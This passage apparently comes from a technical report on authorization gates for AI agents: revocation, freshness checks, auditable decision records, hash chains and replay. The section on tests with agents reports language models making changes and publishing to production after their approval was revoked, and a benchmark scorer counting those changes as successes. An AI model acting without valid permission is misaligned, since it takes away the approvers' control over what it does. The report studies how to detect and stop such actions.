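CommitGate checks for a complete justification before forwarding the action. The system that carries out the action checks again, in the same indivisible step as the change, to catch any revocation since the first check.

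### Failures in products and in tests with agents

Santos-Grueiro found 17 published security advisories for OpenClaw, Cursor and Claude Code in which an approval did not cover what the product did. In five, something changed after the approval. For example, OpenClaw ran an approved script after somebody had rewritten it. In the other twelve, the approval could fail without any such change. For example, a Claude Code user could approve a fixed version of a plugin but get the latest version from a branch with the same name.

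Preventing those twelve failures would have required comparing the approval more closely with the action, and fresher facts would not have helped. The advisories don't show how often such failures happen, and 13 of the 17 concern OpenClaw alone.

A separate study tested whether language models notice that they have lost permission. Five models worked on 18 tasks with rules that allowed a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. During the task, somebody withdrew the approval or changed one of the conditions. The agent either got no signal, received a notice, or had a tool for checking the status. These are the runs in which the agent completed the task without valid permission and no gate stopped it:

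| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

Fable has fewer runs because its provider refused some requests on cybersecurity grounds, which also makes its results harder to compare with the others.

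Notices helped every model. The status tool helped mainly GPT-5.6 Sol, which used it after the change in 34 of 36 runs, while Qwen never did. In 12 of Qwen's 15 failures with a notice, the notice came too late because Qwen had already sent the final change together with the preparatory step.

The first column partly reflects the test's design. Without a signal, the agent had no way to discover that somebody had withdrawn an approval. But it could have found 14 of the 36 changes with ordinary reading tools. In those 14 cases, GPT-5.6 Sol still went ahead without permission 8 times and Gemma 13 times.

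Common measures of success can miss actions that an agent takes after its permission is revoked. Santos-Grueiro added a revocable approval to three customer-service tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark for agents that use tools. When the approval was revoked just before the first change, Gemma, GPT, Fable and Sonnet made the unauthorized change in all 12 unprotected runs. The benchmark's official scorer counted all 12 as successes because it only checks whether the final database matches the expected one.

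The next test used OpenHands, an open-source system for coding agents. The agents fixed two old bugs in a Python library and then published the result. In some runs, the owner revoked permission to publish to production after the agent had seen the approval. When the publishing service checked the state of the code but not the approval, GPT, Fable and Sonnet published without permission in all 12 runs. Their code passed its tests each time. With the approval check, they published nothing to production in the 12 runs where permission was revoked. In 11 of those runs, the agent then published to a staging area, which its instructions separately allowed, and in the other it stopped. Qwen and Gemma rarely got as far as publishing, so their runs provide little evidence.

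LangChain, a widely used framework for building agents, can pause a proposed action for a person's approval, but after approval it carries out the action without checking the facts again. In 23 test runs where the facts changed during this pause, LangChain made 28 changes without valid permission. CommitGate refused all 28 in matching runs. Better instructions to the model could not have prevented these failures, because the model did not run between the change in the facts and the action.

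The LangChain tests also produced refusals that a company may not want. The policy tied each approval to the version of the whole ticket, so a change to a field the agent had never read still caused a refusal. In another case, every model proposed two changes to the same ticket at once, and a person approved both at version 7. The first change moved the ticket to version 8, so CommitGate refused the second. That refusal is right if the person needs to see the result of the first change, but unnecessary if the two changes are unrelated.

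### Passing permission between two services

The final check is simple when the approval and the ticket are in the same database. When they belong to separate services, the ticket service can't check the approval and change the ticket in one step. In Santos-Grueiro's solution, the approval service issues a short-lived permission for one exact action, and the ticket service uses it up in the same step as the change. Santos-Grueiro calls this permission a reservation too, but it doesn't set aside money or stock.

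If somebody revokes the approval after the approval service has issued this permission, the action can still go ahead until the permission expires. Let τ be the permission's lifetime and ε the largest error of either clock. The action can happen at most τ + 2ε after the service issues the permission. With a lifetime of one second and clock errors of up to 50 milliseconds, a revocation could take up to 1.1 seconds to take effect.

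A shorter lifetime reduces this delay but can cause valid actions to fail. In one test, 16 workers shared a client program that typically took 342 milliseconds to use a permission. With a lifetime of 100 milliseconds, almost no actions succeeded. When each worker ran as a separate program, that time fell to about 21 milliseconds and more than 95% of actions succeeded. A lifetime of 300 milliseconds raised the success rate to more than 99%.

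Longer permission lifetimes didn't help when all 16 workers tried to change the same ticket. Only one in 16 succeeded, because the first change made the ticket version recorded in the other permissions out of date.

CommitGate added only 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds to the initial check compared with a simpler program that used the same short-lived permissions. The complete process took about 47 to 57 milliseconds, and the two programs differed by less than a millisecond on average, so most of the time went into steps they shared, such as issuing the permission and recording its use.

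### What revocation can still stop

Withdrawing an agent's permission may not stop all of its work, even if the user expects it to. The agent may already have queued a message, passed part of the task to another agent, started a job at an outside company and completed a payment. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* adds that a delegated agent can keep working after the first agent has changed its plan, and that a retry may repeat an action whose outcome is unknown.

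*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) examines what it takes to stop a long-running agent's work. Cancelling a task is often only a request, which the receiving system may acknowledge before the work has stopped. Revoking an access token blocks actions that check that token, but the agent may have already used it to obtain other credentials or to start a job that never checks it again.

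Their design goes further with two measures. A *root cut* retires the original permission from which all the later ones derive. After the cut, nobody can use it to create or extend other permissions. A *fence* is a check at each system that carries out actions, and it rejects any action that still relies on the retired permission. The effect depends on how far the work has progressed:

| Work at the time | Cancellation | Token revocation | Root cut | Root cut and fences |
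|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queued | May still run | May still run if nothing rechecks the token | May still run | Stopped at the fence |
| Delegated | Other agent may continue | Other credentials may still work | No new permissions, but existing ones may work | Actions stopped at the fence |
| Running | May finish before it stops | May finish if it doesn't recheck the token | May finish | Stopped if the fence comes before the final check |
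| Completed | Stays | Stays | Stays | Stays |

Undoing a completed payment takes a separate action, such as a refund. A fence may also take effect later than the cut. Suppose the user withdraws permission at 10:00:00 and the payment service installs its fence at 10:00:03. A payment that the service accepts at 10:00:02 stands, so the system has to record it as an action from before the fence.

Stopping everything connected with the user can be a mistake too. Suppose an agent does a job for both Alice and Bob, and either person's permission is enough. If Alice withdraws hers, the job may continue only after the system explicitly switches it to Bob's permission, without widening what the job may do. A job that needs both permissions has to stop.

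The system also needs to account for work moving between services. The sender may report an empty queue just after sending a message, and the receiver may report the same just before the message arrives. Both reports are true, but the action can still happen. Zhu and Wang therefore give each transfer of work its own identifier and require a record of its outcome.

The evaluation ran a local prototype through 17 scripted cases, with no outside services. In the central comparison, a worker acknowledged a cancellation after scheduling an action, then tried to carry out the action anyway. The action succeeded in both runs with cancellation alone and in the one run with only a root cut. It failed in both runs that added a fence. These results confirm that the prototype follows its design, but they don't show that payment companies or cloud services offer such fences.

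If an outside service offers no fence, no reliable expiry time and no way to find out what is still running, the user can't know whether the work has stopped. Zhu and Wang's system reports this case as "indeterminate", however long the service has been silent.

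## Recording a decision so that it can be replayed

An engineer may investigate a failed restart weeks later, after the line's mode, the restart rule and the gate's software have changed. The engineer then depends on the *decision record*, the stored account of the decision's inputs, rules, result and later outcome. If the record is complete, the engineer can *replay* the decision, that is, run it again from the stored inputs to see whether it gives the same result.

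In the first conveyor timeline, the gate allowed a restart at 1.05 seconds and the operator paused the line at 1.06. A record of that decision could look like this, if the timeline starts at 10:00:00 (the other details are invented):

| Field | Entry for RESUME | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier and record format | Decision 1207, format 2 | Links later entries to this one |
| Canonical action | RESUME, conveyor 3, proposed at 10:00:01.00 | Allows a rerun of the same request |
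| Policy version | Restart rule 12, with its hash | Identifies the rule in force |
| Evaluator version | Gate software 3.4 | Separates software changes from rule changes |
| Line's mode | RUN, version 41, from the shared store | Input to the rule |
| Gripper | OPEN, version 18, from the shared store | Input to the rule |
| Observation times | Mode 09:58:12.00, gripper 09:59:40.00 | Give the age of each fact |
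| Decision time | 10:00:01.05 | Input to any rule that uses the time |
| Result | PERMIT | Comparison with the replay |
| Reason | RUN, OPEN, request less than 5 s old | Shows which conditions decided the case |
| Release | 10:00:01.08 | Shows when the command left the gate |
| Effect | Belt started at 10:00:01.10, mode PAUSED, version 42 | Shows the controller's state at the effect |

When the gate decides, it can record everything up to and including the reason. The release and the effect come later and should be new entries that refer to decision 1207, so that nobody has to edit the original. *The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) describes a log built this way, in which an event can carry the identifier of the event that triggered it. The gate's last check, at 10:00:01.07, also needs its own entry because the gate read the facts again.

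Fatmi's example record is shorter. It contains a hash of the canonical action, the policy version, a digest of the state, the result, the time and the hash of the previous record. It has no evaluator version, so if a bug fix in a later release of the gate changes the result of a replay, an auditor can't tell from the record which release made the original decision. The planner's original request is also worth keeping. If the gate misread "conveyor 8" as "conveyor 3" when it normalized the request, the canonical form alone wouldn't show the mistake.

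The reason recorded for a refusal has to show whether the rule worked or the gate lacked data. *Operationalizing Reconstructive Authority* defines seven decision codes for this purpose. For example, they distinguish a required fact that the system can't observe from one it can observe only with too much uncertainty.

A record can contain enough for a replay but too little for an investigation. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) gives the example of a payment with a fraud score of 0.72, which passes because the threshold for review is 0.75, and later turns out to be fraudulent. A replay confirms that the score was below the threshold, but it doesn't show whether the threshold was sensible for that kind of payment. Solozobov's record format therefore also covers the quality of the decision and any human override. For the conveyor, the record could link to the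 risk assessment behind rule 12 and to the supervisor's confirmation, if there was one.

According to Solozobov's analysis, systems with explicit rules can fill five of the format's six groups of fields almost automatically, while multi-agent systems can fill none, because the decision and its evidence are spread across the agents. An action gate avoids part of this problem because its own decision happens in one place, even though several agents may have contributed to the proposal.

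### Values, references and digests

The mode and the gripper's state take up a few bytes, so the gate can store both values. For a larger state, it might store a reference instead, such as "version 41 in the controller's history". A reference works only as long as the system that holds the state keeps that version. Permission systems like Zanzibar delete old versions, so the owner of the data and the owner of the record have to agree on how long to keep each version.

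Storing only a digest saves even more space, but the auditor can't run the restart rule on a digest or recover a deleted state from it. A SHA-256 digest has 256 bits, whereas a 64 KB state has more than 500,000. A huge number of different states therefore share each digest, and nobody has a practical way to calculate the right one. A digest is still useful for confirming that a retained file is unchanged.

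The one exception is a state with so few possible values that the engineer can hash them all and see which one matches. For example, a state that contains only a mode (RUN or PAUSED) and a gripper position (OPEN or CLOSED) has four possible combinations. In the same way, someone who obtains the digest of an employee's salary can hash every plausible salary until one matches, so hashing personal data does not make it anonymous. Adding a long random value before hashing prevents such guesses, as long as that value stays secret.

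### What was true and what the gate had received

A fact needs two times in the record if an investigator is to judge the gate fairly. *Event time* is when something happened, and *knowledge time* is when the news of it reached the system that made the decision. For the conveyor they differ by 30 milliseconds:

| Mode | Event time | Knowledge time (shared store) |
|---|---|---|
| RUN | 09:58:11.97 | 09:58:12.00 |
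| PAUSED | 10:00:01.06 | 10:00:01.09 |

At 10:00:01.07, when the gate made its last check, the line was PAUSED but the store still held RUN. A replay of that check has to use RUN, because that was the gate's input. To find out whether the restart was dangerous, the engineer has to use PAUSED. If the record keeps only one time per fact, the engineer can easily confuse the two values and blame the gate for missing a pause it could not detect.

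Corrections can create the same confusion. If a technician discovers on Tuesday that a value from Monday was wrong, the correction should be a new entry with Monday as its event time and Tuesday as its knowledge time. Overwriting Monday's value would make it impossible to replay Monday's decision correctly.

Policies also have two dates, since a legal rule can become known before it applies. *VeriWeave Govern* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) presents a gate for business agents that can allow an action, refuse it or send it to a person for review. The gate can separate the two dates because it takes the policy version, the evaluation time and a snapshot of the policy's sources as inputs to the decision. In one test, the snapshot of legal sources dates from 17 August 2026 and includes duties under the EU's AI Act that apply only from 2 December 2027. The test evaluates the scenarios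 about those duties as of a later date. A gate that used the publication date alone would enforce them more than a year too early.

Mohsenzadegan and colleagues also removed VeriWeave's controls one at a time in tests on 60,000 synthetic cases. Without the control they call temporal replay, the gate wrongly allowed 6.65% of the cases, compared with none for the full system, and accuracy fell from 98.9% to 91.6%. The answer key follows the same principles as the gate, so the test shows that dates and policy versions matter in cases like these, but not how often they cause errors in a real company. It also doesn't measure how often a replay matches the original decision.

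### What a hash chain can detect

A record is useful as evidence only if people can trust that nobody has altered it. Fatmi's prototype and VeriWeave both use a *hash chain*, in which the hash of each record also covers the hash of the record before it. With Rᵢ for record i and ‖ for joining two pieces of data, VeriWeave calculates

hᵢ = SHA256(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ Rᵢ)

If somebody changes decision 1207 from PERMIT to DENY, its hash changes. The stored hash of 1208 depends on 1207's old hash, so it no longer matches, and neither does any later hash. Removing 1207 or swapping it with 1208 breaks the chain in the same way.

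An attacker who controls the whole store can get around this by changing 1207 and recalculating every hash after it. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues acknowledge that the chain alone can't detect such a rewrite. One remedy is to send the latest hash to a separate organization at regular intervals. If that happens every minute, a rewrite of anything older than a minute contradicts a hash the attacker can't change. The gate can also sign each hash with a secret key, which stops an attacker who has the store but not the key.

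Other problems need evidence from outside the log:

| Problem | Does the chain detect it? | What could detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone edits a record but not the later hashes | Yes | The chain itself |
| Someone deletes the newest records | No | A copy of the latest hash kept elsewhere |
| The first record contains a false starting state | No | An independent record of the starting state |
| The gate releases a command without recording it | No | The controller's own count of commands |
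| An attacker takes over the gate and writes false records | No | Records from the controller |

A false first record is a problem because every later record can be consistent with it. A company could invent a month of decisions in one evening and chain them together, and every hash would match. Only a hash that someone outside the company had received during that month would expose the fraud.

Numbering the records doesn't reliably catch omissions either. If the gate skips a command, it can give the next number to the following command, leaving no gap. Comparing the log with the controller's records would work better. If the controller received 240 commands and the log contains 239 releases, the log is missing one. A signature doesn't help against an attacker who has taken over the gate, since the gate holds the signing key.

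VeriWeave's chain passed its integrity check after a test of the running service, which shows that the software writes a valid chain. The tests included forged and outdated evidence but no attack on the stored records, so they don't show whether the software detects tampering.

### Replay, re-evaluation and counterfactual tests

People often say "run it again" without specifying which inputs to use. Three tests of decision 1207 can give different answers, and none of them is wrong. In this example, the plant has since adopted rule 13, which also requires a closed safety guard, and the line is now paused for maintenance:

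| Test | Policy | Facts | Result | What it shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Rule 12 | RUN, OPEN | PERMIT | The gate followed its rule |
| Re-evaluation | Rule 13 | PAUSED, OPEN, guard open | DENY | The gate would refuse the request now |
| Counterfactual | Rule 12 | PAUSED, OPEN | DENY | The mode alone can change the result |

If the replay had returned DENY, the engineer would look for a bug, a missing input, a different software version or an altered record. The DENY in the second row is no reason to criticize the original decision, because both the rule and the facts have changed since then.

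A *counterfactual* test changes one input and keeps the rest. Applied to this accident, it shows that rule 12 would have stopped the restart if the pause had reached the store before the gate's last check. To prevent this failure, the plant therefore needs fresher data or a check at the controller, not a new rule.

VeriWeave produces such tests automatically. In one example, the gate allows an action. If the main supporting evidence is removed, the same action goes to a person for review. If the action is instead changed to send secret data to an external destination, the gate refuses it. This second change alters two facts at once, so it doesn't show whether either alone would have led to the refusal. A refusal in the second row of the conveyor table has the same weakness.

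Mohsenzadegan and colleagues distinguish historical replay from *re-execution*, which runs the stored inputs through the current software. Re-execution is a good way to test an upgrade. If release 3.5 of the gate refuses decision 1207 under the same rule and facts, the software must be the cause.

A matching replay is weak evidence that the policy is good. For Mohsenzadegan and colleagues, two people independently judged 150 scenarios using summaries of EU and Austrian law, and they agreed on every one. VeriWeave sent 30 of the scenarios for review even though both people would have allowed them. Those 30 decisions would replay perfectly, but each would still waste a reviewer's time.

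### Replaying a language model's answers

Replaying the gate's decision shows why it allowed RESUME but not why the planner proposed it. The planner uses a language model, which might propose RESUME on one run and waiting on the next. Nakajima's system, ActiveGraph, deals with this by storing the model's answer.

On the first run, the agent calls the model, and the log stores the answer with a hash of the complete request, which covers the instructions, the messages, the model's name, the available tools and the required output format. During a replay, the agent's code prepares the same request, and ActiveGraph finds the matching hash and returns the stored answer without calling the model. ActiveGraph handles answers from tools the same way, so replaying a successful RESUME doesn't start the belt again.

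The replay is exact because it reuses the stored answer, but the original model call remains as unpredictable as before. The replay returns a recorded RESUME every time, even if the model would have proposed it in only one run out of ten. One logged request in Nakajima's example has a temperature of zero and the label `deterministic: true`, but the studies of model judges found that answers can vary even at temperature zero.

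The code around the model must be deterministic, like the repaired restart rule, and must make all outside calls through ActiveGraph. Nothing enforces these rules in advance, but a *strict* replay checks them afterwards by comparing each new event with the recorded one and stopping at the first difference. Loading a run defaults to a *permissive* replay, which makes a new model call if someone has edited the prompt, so an auditor should choose the strict mode.

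The gate reads the line's mode twice, once to validate the request and again for the last check. The two reads send identical requests, but one can return RUN and the other PAUSED. Both requests have the same hash, so the log also has to record which answer belonged to which read. Nakajima doesn't discuss this case.

In the main demonstration, an agent researched three companies for a possible investment. The run produced 671 events with 103 model calls and 48 tool calls, and a second run produced a byte-identical log. Both runs used prerecorded answers, so the match shows that the surrounding code is repeatable but does not test a live model.

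ActiveGraph can also *fork* a run, which means copying its history up to a chosen event and continuing from there with a change. A fork at step 150 of a 200-step run reuses the stored answers for the first 149 steps. Forking tests how the whole agent would have behaved with the change, including how it would have reacted to a refusal, which a replay of old proposals can't show. The agent may make new model calls after the fork, so some differences from the original run may be due to chance. The engineer should run several forks with the change and several without it, and disconnect any tool that could start a real conveyor.

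### Full copies, change logs and samples

Writing a record takes little time, though storage can be a bigger problem. With four requests running at once, VeriWeave took 10.4 milliseconds on average to handle each one, including checking the evidence, applying the policy and saving the record.

Fatmi's prototype processed 7,800 actions a minute with one worker and 64 KB of state. Saving the whole state with every decision at that rate would take about 0.5 GB a minute, or 720 GB a day. A short record with digests needs roughly 300 bytes, or 3.4 GB a day, but isn't enough on its own to replay a decision.

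A *change log* stores the state once and then only the changes to it. To reconstruct the state at a given moment, the engineer starts from the last full copy and applies the changes up to that point. If the state changes 100 times a second and each change takes 100 bytes, the methods compare as follows, before compression:

| Method | Storage per day | Decisions an auditor can replay |
|---|---|---|
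| Full copy with every decision | 720 GB | All |
| Change log and a short record of every decision | 4 GB | All, if no change is missing |
| Full copy for 1% of decisions, short record for the rest | 11 GB | 1% |

In this example, the change log takes less storage than the sample and covers every decision, but one missing change can make every later state wrong until the next full copy. Reconstruction also gets slower as the log grows. ActiveGraph has no intermediate copies yet, so it must replay a run of a million events from the beginning. With a full copy every hour, the system in the table would apply at most 360,000 changes to reconstruct any state.

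None of this is necessary for the conveyor, because its rule reads only a few values and the gate can store them with each decision in a few hundred bytes. Storing the values this way is the best choice for most gates with simple rules, although the record leaves out facts that the gate never read.

Sampling saves the most when engineers discard the records outside the sample, but the sample is then poor evidence about a particular accident. With a random 1% sample, there is a 99% chance that the record of the harmful restart is gone. *Operationalizing Reconstructive Authority* accepts sampling only if the system keeps a record of every case in which it stopped because it couldn't establish permission, and of every switch between stopping and acting. The samples must also be enough to reconstruct the basis for permission at any time an investigator asks about.

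The first two conditions still let the system drop the records of most actions in a long series of allowed ones, and a wrong approval would be among those actions. The third condition would prevent that, but it is hard to meet without keeping nearly every record. A safer rule is to keep a full record of every action that is hard to undo, whether the gate allowed or refused it, and to sample only harmless actions, such as reading a public document. Solozobov's format allows this mix, with lightweight, sampled and full records.

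Privacy is a reason to record less. If a gate saves a customer's whole file with every refund, the company accumulates copies of personal data that the refund rule never used. Storing only the values that the rule read avoids most of this. A change log can be worse, because it may keep an old address long after the customer has moved, and removing that entry would break the hash chain.

One solution is to store personal values separately and put only a digest, made with a random secret value, in the chain. The company can then delete the address and the secret value without breaking the chain. After that, it can't replay decisions that used the address, so it has to decide in advance how long it may need to replay them.

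### The EU's logging duties

The EU's AI Act requires AI systems that it classifies as high-risk to allow "automatic recording of events (logs) over the lifetime of the system", according to the European Commission's *Article 12* page. The logs must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, follow the system after its sale, and monitor its operation. The level of traceability must suit the system's purpose.

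Article 12 doesn't generally require systems to store policy versions or input values, or to be able to reproduce an earlier decision exactly. It specifies what logs must contain only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as faces. Those logs must include the time of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. Even this minimum leaves out the input data for searches without a match, so an investigator couldn't use it to replay a search that missed someone.

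The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, left the text of Article 12 unchanged but delayed the duty to keep such logs, which is not yet in force. The general start date had been 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into certain regulated products.

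The amendments could also narrow the duty for AI in products. By August 2027, the European Commission has to specify where product law already gives equal or better protection, and in those cases it may limit several of the Act's requirements, including Article 12. Article 12 doesn't apply directly to other products, listed in Section B of the Act's first annex. Many agents will fall outside the duty because they aren't high-risk.

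*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* interprets the duty more broadly. It argues that recording inputs, outputs, times and model versions isn't enough when people and AI systems share high-risk work, because many failures come from unclear roles or poor oversight. Courts or regulators may not adopt this view of what traceability should mean. Even this broader reading concerns how people and the system worked together, not whether a decision can be reproduced exactly.

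### A perfect replay of a wrong decision

On another morning, the gripper at the conveyor is closed around a part, but its position sensor has jammed and reports OPEN. The controller stores OPEN, and the shared store receives the value without noticeable delay. The line is in RUN mode and nobody pauses it. The gate allows RESUME, the controller finds that all versions match, and the belt starts and damages the part.

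The engineer replays the decision that afternoon and gets PERMIT again. The record is complete, every hash matches, and the gate applied the right version of the rule to recent values. A counterfactual test with CLOSED gives DENY, so the rule would have worked with the true position. The value was already wrong before any of the software received it, and the record preserves that wrong value.

A technician then inspects the gripper and finds that the sensor jammed at 08:00. The engineer adds this as a correction, with 08:00 as the event time and the inspection time as the knowledge time, and leaves the original OPEN in place. Because each record includes the source of its values, the engineer can find every other restart since 08:00 that relied on the same sensor.

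## Combining time limits, version checks and records

Time limits and version checks can both catch problems that arise while an approved action waits, though neither would have caught the jammed gripper sensor. A gate that uses both must run its steps in a fixed order.

Suppose an agent wants to deploy build 318 of a payments service to production. Rule 7 allows this if the build has passed its tests, the release manager's approval is in force, no incident is open, and fewer than 1% of the service's requests are failing. The details are invented:

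1. *Fix a snapshot.* At 14:00:00, the gate reads the four facts and stores them with their sources and read times. The test result, the approval and the incident status have version numbers. The error rate changes with almost every measurement, so a version check would block nearly every deployment. It has an age limit of five minutes instead.
2. *Decide.* At 14:00:01, the gate applies rule 7 to the snapshot and gets PERMIT.
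3. *Record.* The gate stores the inputs and the result as decision 1411 before anything can act on them.
4. *Recheck.* The request waits behind another deployment. When its turn comes, the gate checks the age of the error rate, the three versions and the version of the rule.
5. *Act or refuse.* If everything passes, the gate releases the request to the deployment service.
6. *Record the outcome.* The gate stores the result of the recheck and, later, the deployment service's report of what happened.

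The wait can end in four ways:

| Case | During the wait | Recheck | Age of error rate | Versions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | Nothing relevant happens | 14:03:00 | 3 min | All match | Deploy |
| Window expires | The deployment ahead takes too long | 14:07:00 | 7 min | All match | Refuse |
| Relevant fact changes | An engineer opens an incident at 14:01:30 | 14:03:00 | 3 min | New incident status | Refuse |
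| Policy changes | Rule 8, which requires two approvals, replaces rule 7 at 14:02:00 | 14:03:00 | 3 min | Facts match, rule differs | Refuse |

Each of the three refusals has a different next step. If the window has expired, the gate can fetch a new error rate and decide again without involving the agent or the release manager. If there is an open incident, retrying won't help until somebody closes it. After the policy change, the gate can immediately apply rule 8 to the stored facts, which show that a second approval is missing. If rule 8 had changed only the conditions for another service, the same evaluation would have allowed the deployment.

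Zhu and colleagues recommend storing the policy settings when an agent's request becomes a draft, so that reviewers can later see which rules applied then. The gate shouldn't base its final decision on that copy, because a rule may have been tightened while the request was waiting. The specification is ambiguous on this point. Under it, approval triggers execution "under the recorded policy constraints", which a developer could take to mean the stored settings.

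### Why the gate needs both checks

In the incident case, the error-rate reading is well within its age limit, and only the version check stops the deployment. When the window expires, all the versions match, and only the age check shows that the current error rate is unknown.

Versions can also match because the copy being read has stopped receiving updates. Suppose the gate reads the incident status from a copy, and the connection that updates this copy fails at 13:50. An engineer opens an incident at 13:55. The gate reads "no incident, version 88" at 14:00 and again at 14:03, so the versions match. An age check based on the gate's own read time also passes, because the first read was only three minutes earlier.

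To detect this, the source can send its current version every ten seconds, even if nothing has changed, and the gate can measure age from the last message. At 14:00 that message would be ten minutes old, and the gate would refuse the deployment. This method still fails if the program sending the messages reads an outdated cache, because it would keep reporting the wrong version.

Neither check detects an incident that somebody opens just after the recheck. The deployment service could close this gap only for facts it owns.

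### Two linked decisions

The recheck is a separate decision, with a later time, newer inputs and possibly the opposite result. The gate should store it as a new entry, say 1412, that names 1411 as the decision it rechecks. Without this link, an auditor who finds a PERMIT and a DENY for the same deployment can't easily tell whether the gate was inconsistent or the facts changed. If the gate overwrote the first entry with the second, the auditor wouldn't know that it had approved the deployment. The log would show an approval for a deployment that never happened if the gate kept only the first entry.

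In the incident case, a replay of 1411 from its own inputs should still give PERMIT, and a replay of 1412 should give DENY.

D'Agati and colleagues keep separate entries for each stage, which makes near misses visible, where a request passed validation but failed the last check. In Santos-Grueiro's design, CommitGate and the system that carries out the action both record their decisions, along with the identifiers of the evidence and the target of the change. Zhu and colleagues require every execution record to refer to exactly one draft, so an auditor can trace a payment back to the approval and policy settings behind it.

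The linked pairs also help in choosing settings. If most rechecks fail because of age, the window is probably too short for the queue. If most fail because the version changed, but the gate then approves the same action on the new facts, the version probably covers too much.

### What retries cost

When harmless changes cause refusals, the agent can simply try again, but this can get expensive. By the earlier formula, an attempt passes with probability p = exp(−λΔ), where λ is the rate of changes that advance the version and Δ is the time between the two checks. Let N be the expected number of attempts. The first attempt always happens, and with probability 1 − p the agent is back where it started:

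N = 1 + (1 − p)N

Solving for N gives

N = 1/p = exp(λΔ)

This assumes that each attempt passes or fails independently of the others. For a deployment that waits ten minutes for approval, the cost depends heavily on how often the version changes:

| Average time between changes | λΔ | Expected attempts | Expected total wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 0.03 | 1.03 | 10 minutes |
| 25 minutes | 0.4 | 1.5 | 15 minutes |
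| 10 minutes | 1 | 2.7 | 27 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 2 | 7.4 | 74 minutes |

In the last row, the release manager has to approve the same deployment about seven times, and there is a 23% chance that the first ten attempts all fail. If each approval takes 20 minutes instead of ten, λΔ rises to 4, and the agent needs about 55 attempts and 18 hours on average.

Retries can also go on forever. If a script updates the configuration every five minutes and each update advances the version, every ten-minute wait includes a change and no attempt succeeds. The same happens if the freshness window is shorter than the normal delay, so D'Agati and colleagues advise engineers to base the window on measured delays. Limiting the number of attempts would at least end the loop.

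Narrowing the version's scope is usually the best remedy. If the version covers only the payments service instead of the whole production configuration, it may change every five hours instead of every five minutes. The first row of the table then applies, and the gate still detects changes to the payments service.

A reservation can help when another agent's work causes the changes. The agent could reserve the next deployment slot so that no other deployment changes the service during the wait, but the reservation can't prevent incidents.

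After a few failed attempts, the gate can pass the request to a person, but this adds delay, and the request may be out of date again by the time the person answers. This is less of a problem if the person approves only the parts that rarely change, such as the build and its destination. The gate can check the error rate itself after the approval, just before the deployment.

The gate also has to protect itself and its reviewers from an agent stuck in a loop. The reference gateway of Zhu and colleagues accepts up to 240 requests a minute from one key and network address. Requests above that limit can't create drafts, so they don't fill the reviewers' queue. Under the specification, agents should wait longer before each retry.

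An agent may also retry because it never received an answer, even though the action went through. In the same specification, such a retry carries the original request's *idempotency key*, and the gateway returns the earlier result instead of paying twice. A new attempt after a refusal, however, needs a new decision based on current facts.

### Reusing work without reusing permission

Repeating a permission check is quick, but repeating the agent's work may take minutes of model time. *Incremental Consistency Execution for Autonomous Intelligent Systems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for reusing earlier results when a changed input does not affect them.

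In one example, an assistant decides whether a company may buy a piece of equipment directly. The system reruns this step with different prices in a test environment where nothing has real effects, and the answer stays the same from 0 to 50,000. When the price rises from 42,000 to 43,500, the system keeps the old answer without calling the model again. At 53,000, it reruns the step. If the purchasing rules change, the system stops using the range until it has retested it, even for a price of 43,500.

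The method requires the system to check the authorization and the payment's target again immediately before an irreversible action, whether or not it has reused an earlier result. A price within the harmless range can show that the purchase still makes sense, but not that the agent still has permission to pay.

Li and colleagues tested this on 1,200 purchase proposals. The final check blocked 47 in which the system had reused an earlier result but a related permission had changed, and approved the other 1,153. Every block was correct. The researchers report no wrongly approved payments, but they don't describe an independent review of the approvals.

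They also compared the method with repeating every affected step and with an ordinary cache, which discards a stored result when any of its inputs changes:

| Measure | Repeat everything | Ordinary cache | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expensive calls per change | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.18 |
| Time to a consistent result | 380 ms | 120 ms | 65 ms |
| Reused results that passed a later check | – | 91.4% | 98.6% |

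The table is supposed to cover three kinds of task, but the times don't fit that description. The 380 and 65 milliseconds match the results for machine diagnosis alone. In business reporting, another of the tasks, the method saved about 4.2 seconds per update, far more than the 380 milliseconds that repeating everything supposedly took. The reduction in expensive calls is more plausible, though the article doesn't state how many changes the comparison included.

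The last row also means that 1.4% of reused results failed the later check. One reason may be that the tested range excludes only values known to change the answer, so an untested price between two tested ones might still change it. A payment can then have valid permission but be based on an outdated calculation.

### When refusing is the dangerous choice

Suppose a fault in build 318 breaks both the payments service and the monitoring system that reports the error rate. The agent proposes rolling back to build 317. Rule 7 requires the error rate, which the gate can't get, so the gate blocks the rollback and the broken build stays in production. Because the same fault can make a rollback urgent and remove a fact the gate requires, rollbacks need their own rule, which might check only that the earlier build has run successfully before.

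Shraga and colleagues warn that holding an action back is "not inherently safe". In their *freshness contract*, each approval includes the facts and action it covers, the time of observation, a rule for when the approval expires or needs a new check, and a fallback suited to the system.

XAIR checks only the format of a conveyor's stop command. It records any conditions the planner attached to the stop but doesn't evaluate them. If several commands for the same machine arrive together, the stop takes priority.

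Letting the stop through isn't enough if an older start command is still on its way. Suppose the planner decides on RESUME at 10:00:00, another system stops the conveyor at 10:00:02, and RESUME reaches its last check at 10:00:03. If the stop halted the belt but left the line in RUN mode, RESUME would pass its other conditions and start the belt again. XAIR therefore stores the time of the stop and adds a condition to every other command for that conveyor:

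time of last stop ≤ time of the command's decision

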